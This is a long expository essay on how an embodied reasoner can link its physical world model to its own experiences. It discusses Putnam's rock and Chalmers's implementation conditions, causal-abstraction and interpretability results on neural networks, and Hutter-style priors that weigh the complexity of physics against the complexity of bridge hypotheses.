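Since watching can't distinguish a part from its copies, a researcher might instead break parts to find out what they do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 recovered transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

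They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame:

| Effect of the fault | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| one game fails | 186 | 5% |
| two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| all three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, which makes no difference to the result.)

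Jonas and Kording know that the chip has no Donkey Kong transistor, though a naive reader might infer one from these results. Each transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game fails without that transistor if it needs the job done before the first frame. With other games, the transistors in the 5 percent group might look entirely different. A transistor in the 45 percent group may still be essential later in a game, or in an untested game.

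Watching the transistors was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness. A reasoner that built its bridge hypotheses from such correlations could easily mistake one of these transistors for part of its vision.

Damage may still be useful evidence. Jonas and Kording grant that destroying larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal roughly which functions are where. Cai's bridge is similarly rough, with perception on the left and decisions on the right. Single faults don't reveal how the parts work together as adders, registers and a processor. A reasoner can stay away from anvils without knowing this, but it needs to know it to repair or redesign itself.

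Jonas and Kording also suggest that they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing, or had known to look for adders. A reasoner with access to its own program has both advantages. It can add the same two numbers repeatedly and watch which circuits respond. It would do better to test the effects of breaking circuits on a copy of itself, because if it were built like the 6502, a random fault would have a 44 percent chance of stopping all three of its programs.

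### When the physics underneath changes

Suppose Cai has a good bridge hypothesis but then discovers that its physical hypothesis is wrong. The bridge hypothesis refers to tiles, which may not exist in the new physical theory. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for the same problem with goals, where an agent has a goal defined over the states of an old model and needs to translate it into a new one.

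In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new place into a set of probabilities over the old places, along with a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes back. He chooses them as follows:

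1. Start from a place in the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of a move, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹.
2. Compare the answer with the new model's own prediction. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, where T₀ and T₁ are the tables of moves in the old and new models.
3. Check that the two models also predict nearly the same sights.
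4. Do all of this in the other direction, using the new model to imitate the old one.
5. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible. De Blanc measures it by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other.

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was:

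| New place | Old place |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

If U is the old goal, the new goal is U(φ(x)), which, as hoped, assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other place. De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but the middle of the new corridor maps back to itself only 28 percent of the time, because the old model has no corresponding place.

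The same method works for a bridge hypothesis. If B(x) is the experience that goes with state x in the old physics, B(φ(x)) is a first guess for the new physics. This guess preserves only the distinctions in the old model. When Cai learns that its left tile is made of nine smaller tiles, it can keep the entry "the left tile is my sensor", but it must find out by experiment whether all nine do the sensing or only one.

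The method also needs a bridge to start from. Each of de Blanc's models already includes a table of what the agent sees in each state, which is a bridge for perception, and he uses these tables to match the models to each other. He assumes that the agent's possible perceptions and actions stay the same, and leaves the case of replaced sensors and motors for others to work on. He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

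Soares calls this work preliminary and uses diamonds to illustrate what is missing. Suppose an agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. This is about as clear as a goal can be, but the agent's best model of the world may be quantum mechanical, and such a model contains no ready-made list of atoms. If the model is accurate, something in it must correspond to atoms, much as something in a model made of atoms corresponds to water. However, the match may be complicated and full of borderline cases, and nobody knows how to make an agent find it reliably.

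A reasoner should be able to find its own memory more easily than it can find diamonds. If it isn't sure which quantum states correspond to one of its bits, it can set the bit to 1, then to 0, and see what changes. It has no similar test for diamonds, because nothing in its data is guaranteed to change when a diamond appears.

### Is a bridge only a format?

One of Bensinger's readers argued that Cai doesn't need bridges, because it could write each hypothesis as a program that predicts the next colour. One program might simulate tiles and then translate them into colours, while another might predict new colours directly from old ones. If the two always give the same output, the reader argued, they make the same claims about the world, and dividing a hypothesis into physics and a bridge is only a convenience.

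This seems right for a reasoner that only predicts its data. No future colour could favour one version over the other, and Cai could even give both versions equal prior weight.

Cai may want more than correct predictions. If it wants as many gray tiles as possible, it must be able to tell which hypotheses contain many gray tiles, including tiles it will never see. A program that maps colours directly to colours makes the same predictions as the version with tiles, but it can't guide Cai's choices because it has no tiles to count.

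Separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses also helps when the reasoner's hardware changes. Suppose Cai is considering 100 physical hypotheses and the 144 simple bridges, which makes 14,400 combinations. After years of observation it has settled on one, and then an engineer rewires its sensor. If Cai has kept the physics separate, it can keep its physical hypothesis and reconsider only the 144 bridges. It would have no reason to favour the 144 combinations that share the right physics if it treated all 14,400 as unrelated programs. A sophisticated enough program could track which predictions depend on the wiring, but it would then contain a bridge, even if its programmer didn't call it one.

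### Glasses and retinas

Another reader doubted that bridges solve the original problem. If AIXI holds a magnifying glass at the right distance from its camera, everything seen through the glass appears upside down. AIXI can check that the floor is still below it and the lights are still above, and conclude that the glass is flipping the image. It then has a hypothesis about how the world affects its data, but it is just as Cartesian as before. The reader asked how a bridge differs from another magnifying glass. Reading glasses and retinas both alter incoming light, and a reasoner can't tell from a series of such filters which ones are part of itself.

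A longer list of filters wouldn't make AIXI naturalized, because it would only move the point at which the data leave the world and reach the reasoner. But a bridge doesn't need to mark where the self begins. Bensinger describes the line between agent and environment as "a pragmatic and artificial one", often fuzzy and liable to move. A naturalized reasoner's physical description of itself must continue past the last filter to include the circuits that store beliefs and make decisions, and the motor through which it acts on the world.

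Suppose the magnifying glass breaks, the camera breaks, or a magnet scrambles the circuit that chooses actions. A reasoner with a bridge hypothesis about its decisions treats all three as physical events of the same general kind. Unlike AIXI, it can predict that after the third it will choose badly even if its data are perfect.

A reasoner still needs some boundary between the facts it treats as data and everything else. It can't learn without updating on data, and its program has to specify which facts count. But a naturalized reasoner can trace its data to a particular piece of memory, consider whether a fault has altered them, and move the boundary when it gets a new camera.

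## Telling a real implementation from an arbitrary encoding

One of Bensinger's readers pointed out that a reasoner with a complicated enough bridge hypothesis could take itself to be a rock. This hypothesis would arbitrarily pair each momentary arrangement of the rock's atoms with one of the reasoner's thoughts. If Cai believed it, Cai would protect the rock from anvils and neglect the circuits that do its thinking. Bensinger wants bridge hypotheses to match parts to computational states plausibly, which should exclude the rock, but he gives no formal test of plausibility.

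Philosophers of mind have worked on the same problem since the 1980s for a different reason. Many of them hold that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind, which would mean that a rock has every kind of mind if it carries out every computation.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof for automata without inputs:

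1. Choose an object, such as a rock, and a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it.
3. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No total state belongs to two of these sets.
4. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
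5. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
6. Read a as A and b as B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

The same recipe works for any other automaton. John Searle made a similar claim in less detail. As Shagrir reports, Searle argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

The states a and b can be criticized as artificial, since each is just a list of unrelated conditions, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude them. A good bridge can also contain a list, such as the four patterns of three stored copies that all count as a 1.

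*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on this argument to oppose the view that computational structure alone determines consciousness, because rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy would then be conscious too.

### A rock that counts to three

A smaller version makes it easier to see what is wrong. Suppose that a rock passes through four distinct states as it warms up in the sun, and someone reads them with this table:

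| Moment | State of the rock | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | 00 |
| 2 | p₂ | 01 |
| 3 | p₃ | 10 |
| 4 | p₄ | 11 |

Under this mapping, the rock is a two-bit counter. A different right-hand column would make it a counter that runs backwards or a program that plays the first four moves of a chess game.

A real counter, by contrast, can be built from two switches. The right switch flips at every tick, and the left switch flips whenever the right one goes from high voltage to low. The bridge for this counter maps high voltage to 1 and low voltage to 0.

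The rock's table covers only what happened. It has no entry for the rock's fifth state, or for the state the rock would have entered if a cloud had covered the sun. If someone sets the real counter to 10, it goes to 11 at the next tick, and after 11 it starts again at 00. If the counter had a reset button, nothing about the rock would correspond to pressing it.

The table also grows with the length of the run. Each row needs n bits to give an n-bit state, so T steps take about n × T bits. That is only 8 bits here, but 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, for a reasoner with a million bits of memory that runs for a billion steps. The bridge for the two switches stays the same length however long the counter runs.

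We could shorten the table by writing down only the starting state and the rule for counting, and working out the other rows when we need them. But then we would have to count to three ourselves to find out what p₄ means, and the rock would only mark the time.

### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers thinks Putnam's rock doesn't implement the automaton because implementation requires more than the right sequence of states on one occasion. Being in state a must cause the system to go into state b, however it got into a. Putnam's proof that a leads to b assumes we know what will reach the rock from outside during the next minute, and Chalmers objects that this isn't part of the rock's present state. The requirement also applies to states that never occur. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, the rock needs a physical state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D.

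Chalmers then shows that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet this requirement. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. In a rock, a pattern of radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a mark as the dial. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B or between C and D, depending on where it starts. When the dial is at 1, odd clock states count as A and even ones as B. When the dial is at 2, they count as C and D. This mapping makes every transition reliable, including the ones that don't happen. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each starting state leads down a single path that ends in a loop.

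Inputs make the structure richer. A counter with a pause button goes from 01 to 10 if nobody presses the button and stays at 01 if somebody does. A clock moves on either way, so it doesn't implement this counter.

A similar trick works for automata that take inputs, if the object keeps a record of every input it has received. We can read each possible record as the state that the automaton would be in after those inputs. Chalmers shows that any object with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. For example, suppose one device prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime but prints 0 either way. If we give the first device a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as testing for primes. Similarly, two people who behave alike would count as carrying out the same computation if each of them carried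 a video camera and a dial.

Chalmers's solution is to describe computations by states with several components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. He calls such a machine a *combinatorial state automaton*. A physical system implements one if it meets these conditions:

1. The system's internal state divides into parts, one for each component, and each part occupies its own physical region.
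2. One map pairs the states of each part with the values of its component, and similar maps cover the inputs and outputs.
3. For every transition in the automaton's rules, whether or not it ever happens, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input causes the system to enter the matching next state and produce the matching output.

We can test these conditions on the rock by using its left half for the left bit and its right half for the right bit:

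| Stage of warming | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

As long as both halves warm up together, the rock counts correctly. But suppose someone cools the left half to stage 1 while the right half is at stage 2. The rock now reads 01, so the next reading should be 10. If each half moves to its next stage, the left half will be at stage 2 and the right half at stage 3, which reads 00. To reach 10, the left half would have to respond to the right half, as the left switch does when the real counter carries a 1. So the conditions exclude the rock, and almost certainly Searle's wall too.

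### What the conditions still let through

Chalmers admits that his conditions are imperfect. They can be met by a system with three parts, in which every part copies the full contents of all three at each step and adds the latest input. Each part then contains enough history for us to assign it whatever value the automaton requires, even if someone has exchanged parts between two different runs. Chalmers thinks this shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring the same causal mechanism behind every instance of a transition, but leaves the details open. In practice, no system we encounter will work like this, because each part triples in length at every step and is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length after 100 steps.

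The conditions may also be too strict. Many computers move data around their memory and keep a pointer to its current location, so one component doesn't stay in one region. Chalmers proposes treating the pointers as part of a larger automaton that the hardware implements in the ordinary way.

Even under good conditions for what counts as an implementation, a system can implement several computations at once. Suppose that a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. The circuit computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one computation and says that this is harmless as long as they don't implement every computation. Shagrir is more troubled, because if computation is enough for a mind, one system might have several different minds at once. Cai has an easier problem than a philosopher looking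 at the circuit from outside, because it can store a 1 and look at the voltage.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a finite time, every open system (one that its surroundings can affect) goes through the same series of states as any given automaton running its program. If going through those states is enough for a mind, it doesn't matter what the system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking an idle connection could change what a system is experiencing.

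This may be a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness, but it isn't one for bridge hypotheses. Cai wants to know what would happen if a magnet came near its memory or if it chose to go left instead of right, and a match that covers only the actual series of states can't help it predict that.

### Does the encoding do the computing?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a different test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose someone says that a waterfall, suitably interpreted, is playing chess. Aaronson asks how we would use the waterfall to choose a move. We would need one procedure to translate the chess position into a state of the waterfall, and another to translate what the water does into a move. Computer scientists call this kind of translation a *reduction*. If the reduction takes as much work as choosing the move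 without a waterfall, the waterfall hasn't helped.

Nobody has proved that every reduction from chess to waterfalls is useless in this way, though *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) repeats the judgement that this is highly probable. The paper also explains that we can make the test stricter by doing the translation with a kind of computer too weak to solve the chess problem itself. If good moves still come out, something other than the translation must have computed them.

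Aaronson's test is useful for the cases that gave Chalmers trouble. To read the notebook as a prime tester, we have to run a prime tester on the recorded inputs ourselves. To read one of the ever-growing strings, we have to work out what the automaton would have done with that history. The shortened table for the rock fails the test for the same reason.

A good bridge also has to do some computing, such as taking a majority vote over three copies of a bit or checking about 4.2 million cells to see whether a metapixel is on. The amount of computation this takes stays the same throughout the run, while the amount needed to read the notebook keeps growing, so the test is most informative for long computations. It is nearly useless for the two-bit counter, because any procedure that can read a table could also count to three.

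### Testing a match by changing the parts

Chalmers's conditions apply to every possible transition, and a complex machine has too many transitions to check. A more practical approach is to change one part of the machine, see what the rest does, and compare the result with what the computation predicts. *Causal abstraction* is a mathematical theory of such comparisons. Researchers use it mostly to find out which algorithms artificial neural networks have learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to answer the philosophical question of what implementation is.

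Their starting point is this condition:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as a circuit, and H is the high-level computation. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates changes to L into changes to H. On the left, we make a change to L, let it run, and translate the result with τ. On the right, we make the corresponding change to H and let it run. The two sides have to agree for every change that ω covers. The condition for an exact coarse-graining was similar, but it didn't involve making changes to either system.

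Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm compares the objects in the first pair and stores the result in B₁ (1 for same, 0 for different), does the same for the second pair using B₂, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

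Geiger and colleagues wrote out a small neural network by hand that implements this algorithm. For the first pair, one unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, and another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first. If a number doesn't exceed the other, its unit holds 0. The map reads B₁ as 1 when the two units are equal. Here is how we could test it:

1. Run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
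2. Run it on 1, 0, 1, 1. The two units for the first pair now hold 1 and 0, so B₁ is 0.
3. Run it on 0, 0, 1, 1 again, but replace the values of those two units with 1 and 0.

The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to no, because B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1. The network's answer does change, although its input is the same. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar answer to Putnam. It argues that an arbitrary assignment of labels fails because nothing lawful in the rock corresponds to changing a variable in the computation.

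Trained networks rarely divide into parts as neatly as one written by hand. In a network trained on the same task, earlier work by Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that served as B₁ and B₂, but did find counterparts to both after rotating the space of activations. With two neurons, for example, the useful quantities might be the sum and difference of their activities rather than either activity alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, which redescribes the system in new variables without losing information, before grouping the variables into parts. In their account, a system implements a computation if the match holds after some translation from an allowed class.

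That makes the choice of class very important. They describe a second circuit with two inner components. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D₂ computes the whole answer from all four inputs and passes it on. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal, this circuit also passes as an implementation of the algorithm. But to set B₁ to 1, we have to both change D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it uses only the second pair.

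Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count this as an implementation, because it gives us full control over the circuit in principle, but they grant that it may be a poor explanation. It would be a bad bridge for Cai. If a magnet forced D₁ to 0, a bridge that located the first comparison in D₁ would lead Cai to expect wrong answers, but the answers would stay correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under corresponding changes doesn't reveal where in the low-level system each high-level variable is.

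### Any network, any algorithm

If we allow every possible translation, the rock problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any neural network then implements any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite texts satisfy this.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
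3. Every layer has states that would make the network produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers to the task that the algorithm solves.

The proof is a more sophisticated version of Putnam's trick. In effect, the map contains the algorithm's answers, as the table contained the rock's. Because a real number can have infinitely many digits, a single coordinate can identify the whole input, and the map rewrites each layer so that every coordinate does. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs then creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. The map assigns this combination to an unused state of the layer that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused states, because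 there are uncountably many states and only countably many combinations.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi find a mango and that Kristi gives it to someone, and has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers scored each map by how often an interchange intervention produced the output the algorithm predicted.

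With a flexible non-linear map, the score reached 100 percent even on untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. The researchers could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models after full training, though these still couldn't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage. Since the model couldn't have been running the algorithm before it learned the task, the map must have been doing much of the computation.

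Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, which suggests that allowing only linear maps would solve the problem. The dilemma in the title is that this restriction would also miss information that some networks seem to store in ways no linear map can reveal. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps in this case but can't justify the preference formally.

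Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, and note that the necessary maps are complex and hard to find. That was true of one algorithm for the task with two pairs, where every kind of map scored only about 50 percent, but ordinary training found the maps for the language models. A better reason for optimism is that the maps scored low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data.

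### Simple maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps isn't enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connect its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. We can then swap values between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction of activity that controls the verb. With this swap, the difference in gender changes the verb, and the model seems to contain a rule that women take plural verbs.

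The researchers produced this false rule in a real model, without adding a neuron, by using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found a more worrying case in arithmetic. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a model has an inner variable for carrying, then moving its value from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Using the map, the researchers found two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that allowed this kind of control. But the model evidently didn't need this supposed carrying variable to add. It normally got 99.1 percent of two-digit sums right, and it still got 98.8 percent right when they removed those two dimensions. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent.

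Exchanging a part's values shows that the part can control the result, while removing the part shows whether the ordinary computation relies on it. The evidence from removal isn't conclusive. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a part that the computation normally uses may seem unnecessary. A part can also be necessary for a behavior without being specific to it, as many of the transistors in the processor Jonas and Kording studied were for Donkey Kong.

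### Which restrictions do the work

No single restriction excludes all of these false matches:

| False match | What it gets right | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| rock with a table | the series of states that occurred | other starting states |
| clock and dial | reliable transitions from every state | inputs |
| notebook that "tests for primes" | every input and output | separate components, or the work of reading it |
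| ever-growing strings | separate components | their size, or the work of reading them |
| language model with a very flexible map | exchanges with familiar names | exchanges with new names |
| unused carrying variable | exchanges under a simple map | removing it |

A philosopher who wants to know whether a rock has a mind needs restrictions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that every scientific account involves choosing variables and boundaries. Cai needs the bridge to predict its own perceptions, thoughts and actions, so it can choose the variables and boundaries that serve that purpose.

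The rock's table is useless for this purpose because Cai would already have to know what it will be thinking in the next minute to fill in that row. A good bridge must exist before the events it covers, and it must include states that never occur, because Cai compares actions that it won't take. If reading a part takes as much work as repeating the whole computation, Cai gains nothing by looking at the part.

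Separate regions are required for a similar reason. A magnet or an anvil acts on a place, so a bridge meant to predict damage has to describe what is there. In a trained network, this may require two descriptions. The sum and difference of two neurons may best predict what the network does when it is working normally. But destroying one neuron changes both the sum and the difference at once, and Cai can predict this only if its bridge also includes the neurons themselves.

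Geiger and colleagues likewise justify limits on the map by how well the resulting map predicts new cases. They cite work in which inner variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. They expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. If so, designers shouldn't restrict Cai to one type of map. It would be better for Cai to fit its bridge to some of its experience and test it on the rest, which should include changes to its hardware.

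Even then, Cai can run only a finite number of tests, and a long enough bridge can contain a special entry for each one. Tests alone will never exclude every arbitrary match, so Cai also needs a prior that gives less weight to longer bridges.

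## Weighing the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics

Such a prior has to cover the physics as well as the bridge, because a reasoner can often simplify one by complicating the other. Suppose the tile to Cai's west looks cyan, then yellow, then magenta, in a repeating cycle. Cai could hypothesize that the tile changes from black to white to gray and that each shade always appears as the same colour. Or it could hypothesize that the tile is always black and that the bridge changes, so that black looks cyan, then yellow, then magenta. Both hypotheses fit the colours and need the same rule for the cycle, but the first puts it in the physics and the second puts it in the bridge.

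### Hypotheses A and B

Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses for its sixteen colours. Hypothesis A keeps Cai's simple bridge, in which each shade of tile always shows up as the same colour, but it needs fairly complicated laws to make the tiles change in the right way. Hypothesis B links tiles to colours in a more complicated way, so it doesn't need most of those laws. Both fit the data, but they predict different future colours.

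Bensinger doesn't say how long the two hypotheses are, so the description lengths in this table are invented:

| Hypothesis | Bits of physics | Bits of bridge | Total | Total if bridge bits count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 66 | 63 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 70 | 55 |

Each extra bit halves the prior probability. A is 4 bits shorter in total, so it leads by 2^4, or 16 to 1. If bridge bits count for half as much, B is 8 bits shorter and leads by 256 to 1. If Cai had no other hypotheses, this change in weighting would lower its confidence in A from 94 percent to 0.4 percent on the same data.

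The answer therefore depends on how heavily bridge complexity is weighted relative to physics complexity. If a bridge bit counts r times as much as a physics bit, A's total is 60 + 6r and B's is 40 + 30r, and the two are equal when r is 5/6. If bridge bits count for nothing, B is favored by about a million to 1. If they count double, A is favored by about 268 million to 1. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger warns that designers who draw a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses might not give the two kinds the right penalties.

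More data can often make up for a badly chosen rate. Suppose both hypotheses allow for some noise. When they disagree about the next colour, each assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own prediction and 0.1 to the other's. Every time A's prediction comes true, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 9, so three such colours more than cancel B's lead of 256 to 1. But if the hypotheses disagree only about what would happen when an anvil hits a certain tile, Cai has to rely on its prior.

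### An apricot and a world of colours

According to Bensinger, a reasoner that penalizes complicated bridges too little may conclude that the universe is a single apricot, and that each of its atoms has a separate bridge to some complex experience. If the reasoner penalizes them too much, it will prefer the simplest bridge possible, under which to exist is to be experienced. It would then believe that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, which for Cai would be patches of cyan, yellow and magenta.

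The apricot hypothesis is easy to reject if the full complexity of its bridge counts against it. An apricot contains about 10^24 atoms, so picking out one takes about 80 bits, and matching it to one of three colours takes another 1.6. Cai could write down the colour itself in 1.6 bits. The apricot hypothesis is therefore about fifty times as long as a plain list of the data, and it can't predict the next entry, just as the table for the rock can't.

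A world of coloured patches is harder to reject because it is sometimes the shortest hypothesis. If Cai had only ever seen cyan, yellow and magenta in a fixed cycle, a short law for patches would predict its data perfectly. But when Cai turns its sensor around, covers it or adds a second one, all of its colours change together. In a world of tiles, this follows from where the sensors are and what is in front of them. A world of patches needs further laws to produce the same changes, and because it contains no sensor, it cannot represent an anvil crushing one.

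### The cost of pointing to the reasoner

A bridge also has to specify where in the world the reasoner is. Naming one of the nine tiles in Cai's first model takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. After the seven splittings that gave Cai room to store a million bits, the whole grid has 9^8 tiles, about 43 million, and naming one takes 25.4 bits.

If Cai had to identify its sensor by naming one of the smallest tiles, the finer grid would start with a handicap of about 4.8 million to 1, only because it has more places. That would be a bad reason to reject it, since the coarser grid has no room for Cai's thoughts. Cai can avoid most of this penalty by describing the sensor's location at the larger scale. Naming the middle block among the original nine still takes 3.2 bits, and choosing one of its four sides takes 2 more, so "the left side of the middle block" takes 5.2 bits instead of 25.4. The hypothesis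 already includes the coarse-graining that defines the blocks, so the bridge can refer to them without using more bits to define them again.

In the real universe, too, pointing to an observer takes fewer bits than one might expect. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, imagines sorting all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation. There have been roughly 3 × 10^22, so the Sun's number on the list takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. The cryptographer Hal Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, locates the observer by position instead, and estimates that it takes about 300 bits to specify a brain-sized piece of space in the visible universe. This seems about right, since the visible universe has room for roughly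 3 × 10^83 brains, and choosing one of those places takes 277 bits.

Hutter's total is lower partly because he doesn't count the bits needed to describe how to recognise stars, planets and people in a world made of particles. Still, either figure is small compared with the length of a program for the physics. He guesses that a program for the known laws, including gravity, would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The 111 bits add less than 1 percent. This is why he thinks it was reasonable for astronomers to move people from the centre of the universe to an unremarkable spot in a much bigger one.

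### Hutter's complete theory

Hutter proposes to judge theories of everything by adding the two costs together. A world program q produces the whole history of a universe as a string of bits. An observer program s reads that string and extracts what one observer perceives, for example the recording of a particular video camera. The program s contains the camera's location, its direction and the limits of what it can register. Hutter calls the pair a *complete theory of everything*. From the pairs that reproduce all of the observer's data so far, he selects the one with the smallest value of:

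Length(q) + Length(s)

The reasoner then runs this pair to predict its future data. In effect, q is a physical hypothesis and s is a bridge hypothesis, although s covers only perception and doesn't link any part of the world to a belief or a decision.

One of Hutter's examples is the dispute over whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre, judged by the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Earth-centred model describes the sky more or less as astronomers see it, so its observer program is simple, but its physics is full of special parameters. The Sun-centred model has simpler physics, but its observer program must convert the planets' positions into the view from a moving Earth. If the two models were equally accurate, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its physics saved more bits than the conversion added. The Earth-centred model resembles Hypothesis A and the Sun-centred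 one resembles Hypothesis B, so a more complicated bridge is sometimes worth having.

For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term, |log₂ P(data)|. He calculates P(data) by summing over possible worlds, as in the formula for physical and bridge hypotheses. Suppose Cai has a bridge that gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. A correct prediction then adds 0.15 bits and a wrong one adds 4.3. If one prediction in ten is wrong, the average is about 0.57 bits per colour. An exact bridge that is 30 bits longer would still have a higher total after sixteen colours, but it would have a lower total after about 53.

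The sum counts both kinds of bits equally, and Hutter's argument for preferring short programs supports this. If the computer ignores anything after the end of a working program, each hypothesis can be padded with filler to make programs of exactly 100 bits. Hypothesis A takes up 66 bits and leaves 34 for filler, so 2^34 of all 100-bit programs are versions of A. Hypothesis B takes up 70 bits and leaves 30, so 2^30 are versions of B. If every 100-bit program is equally likely, A is 16 times as likely as B, even though the reasoner was never told to prefer simplicity. The count is the same whether the bits before the filler describe tiles or link them to colours.

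This seems to be the best available reason for a one-to-one rate. But it depends on the language the programs are written in and on the assumption that all programs of a given length are equally likely, which Hutter can't prove.

### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had suggested something similar about ten years earlier. *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (Finney, 1999) describes the problem that led to his suggestion. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print every possible pattern, including one that matches any given mind. If only the length of the program mattered, people should conclude that they are probably the product of a counting program. Dai proposed adding the length of the information needed to find the mind in the output. For the counting program, that information is about as long as a full description of the mind.

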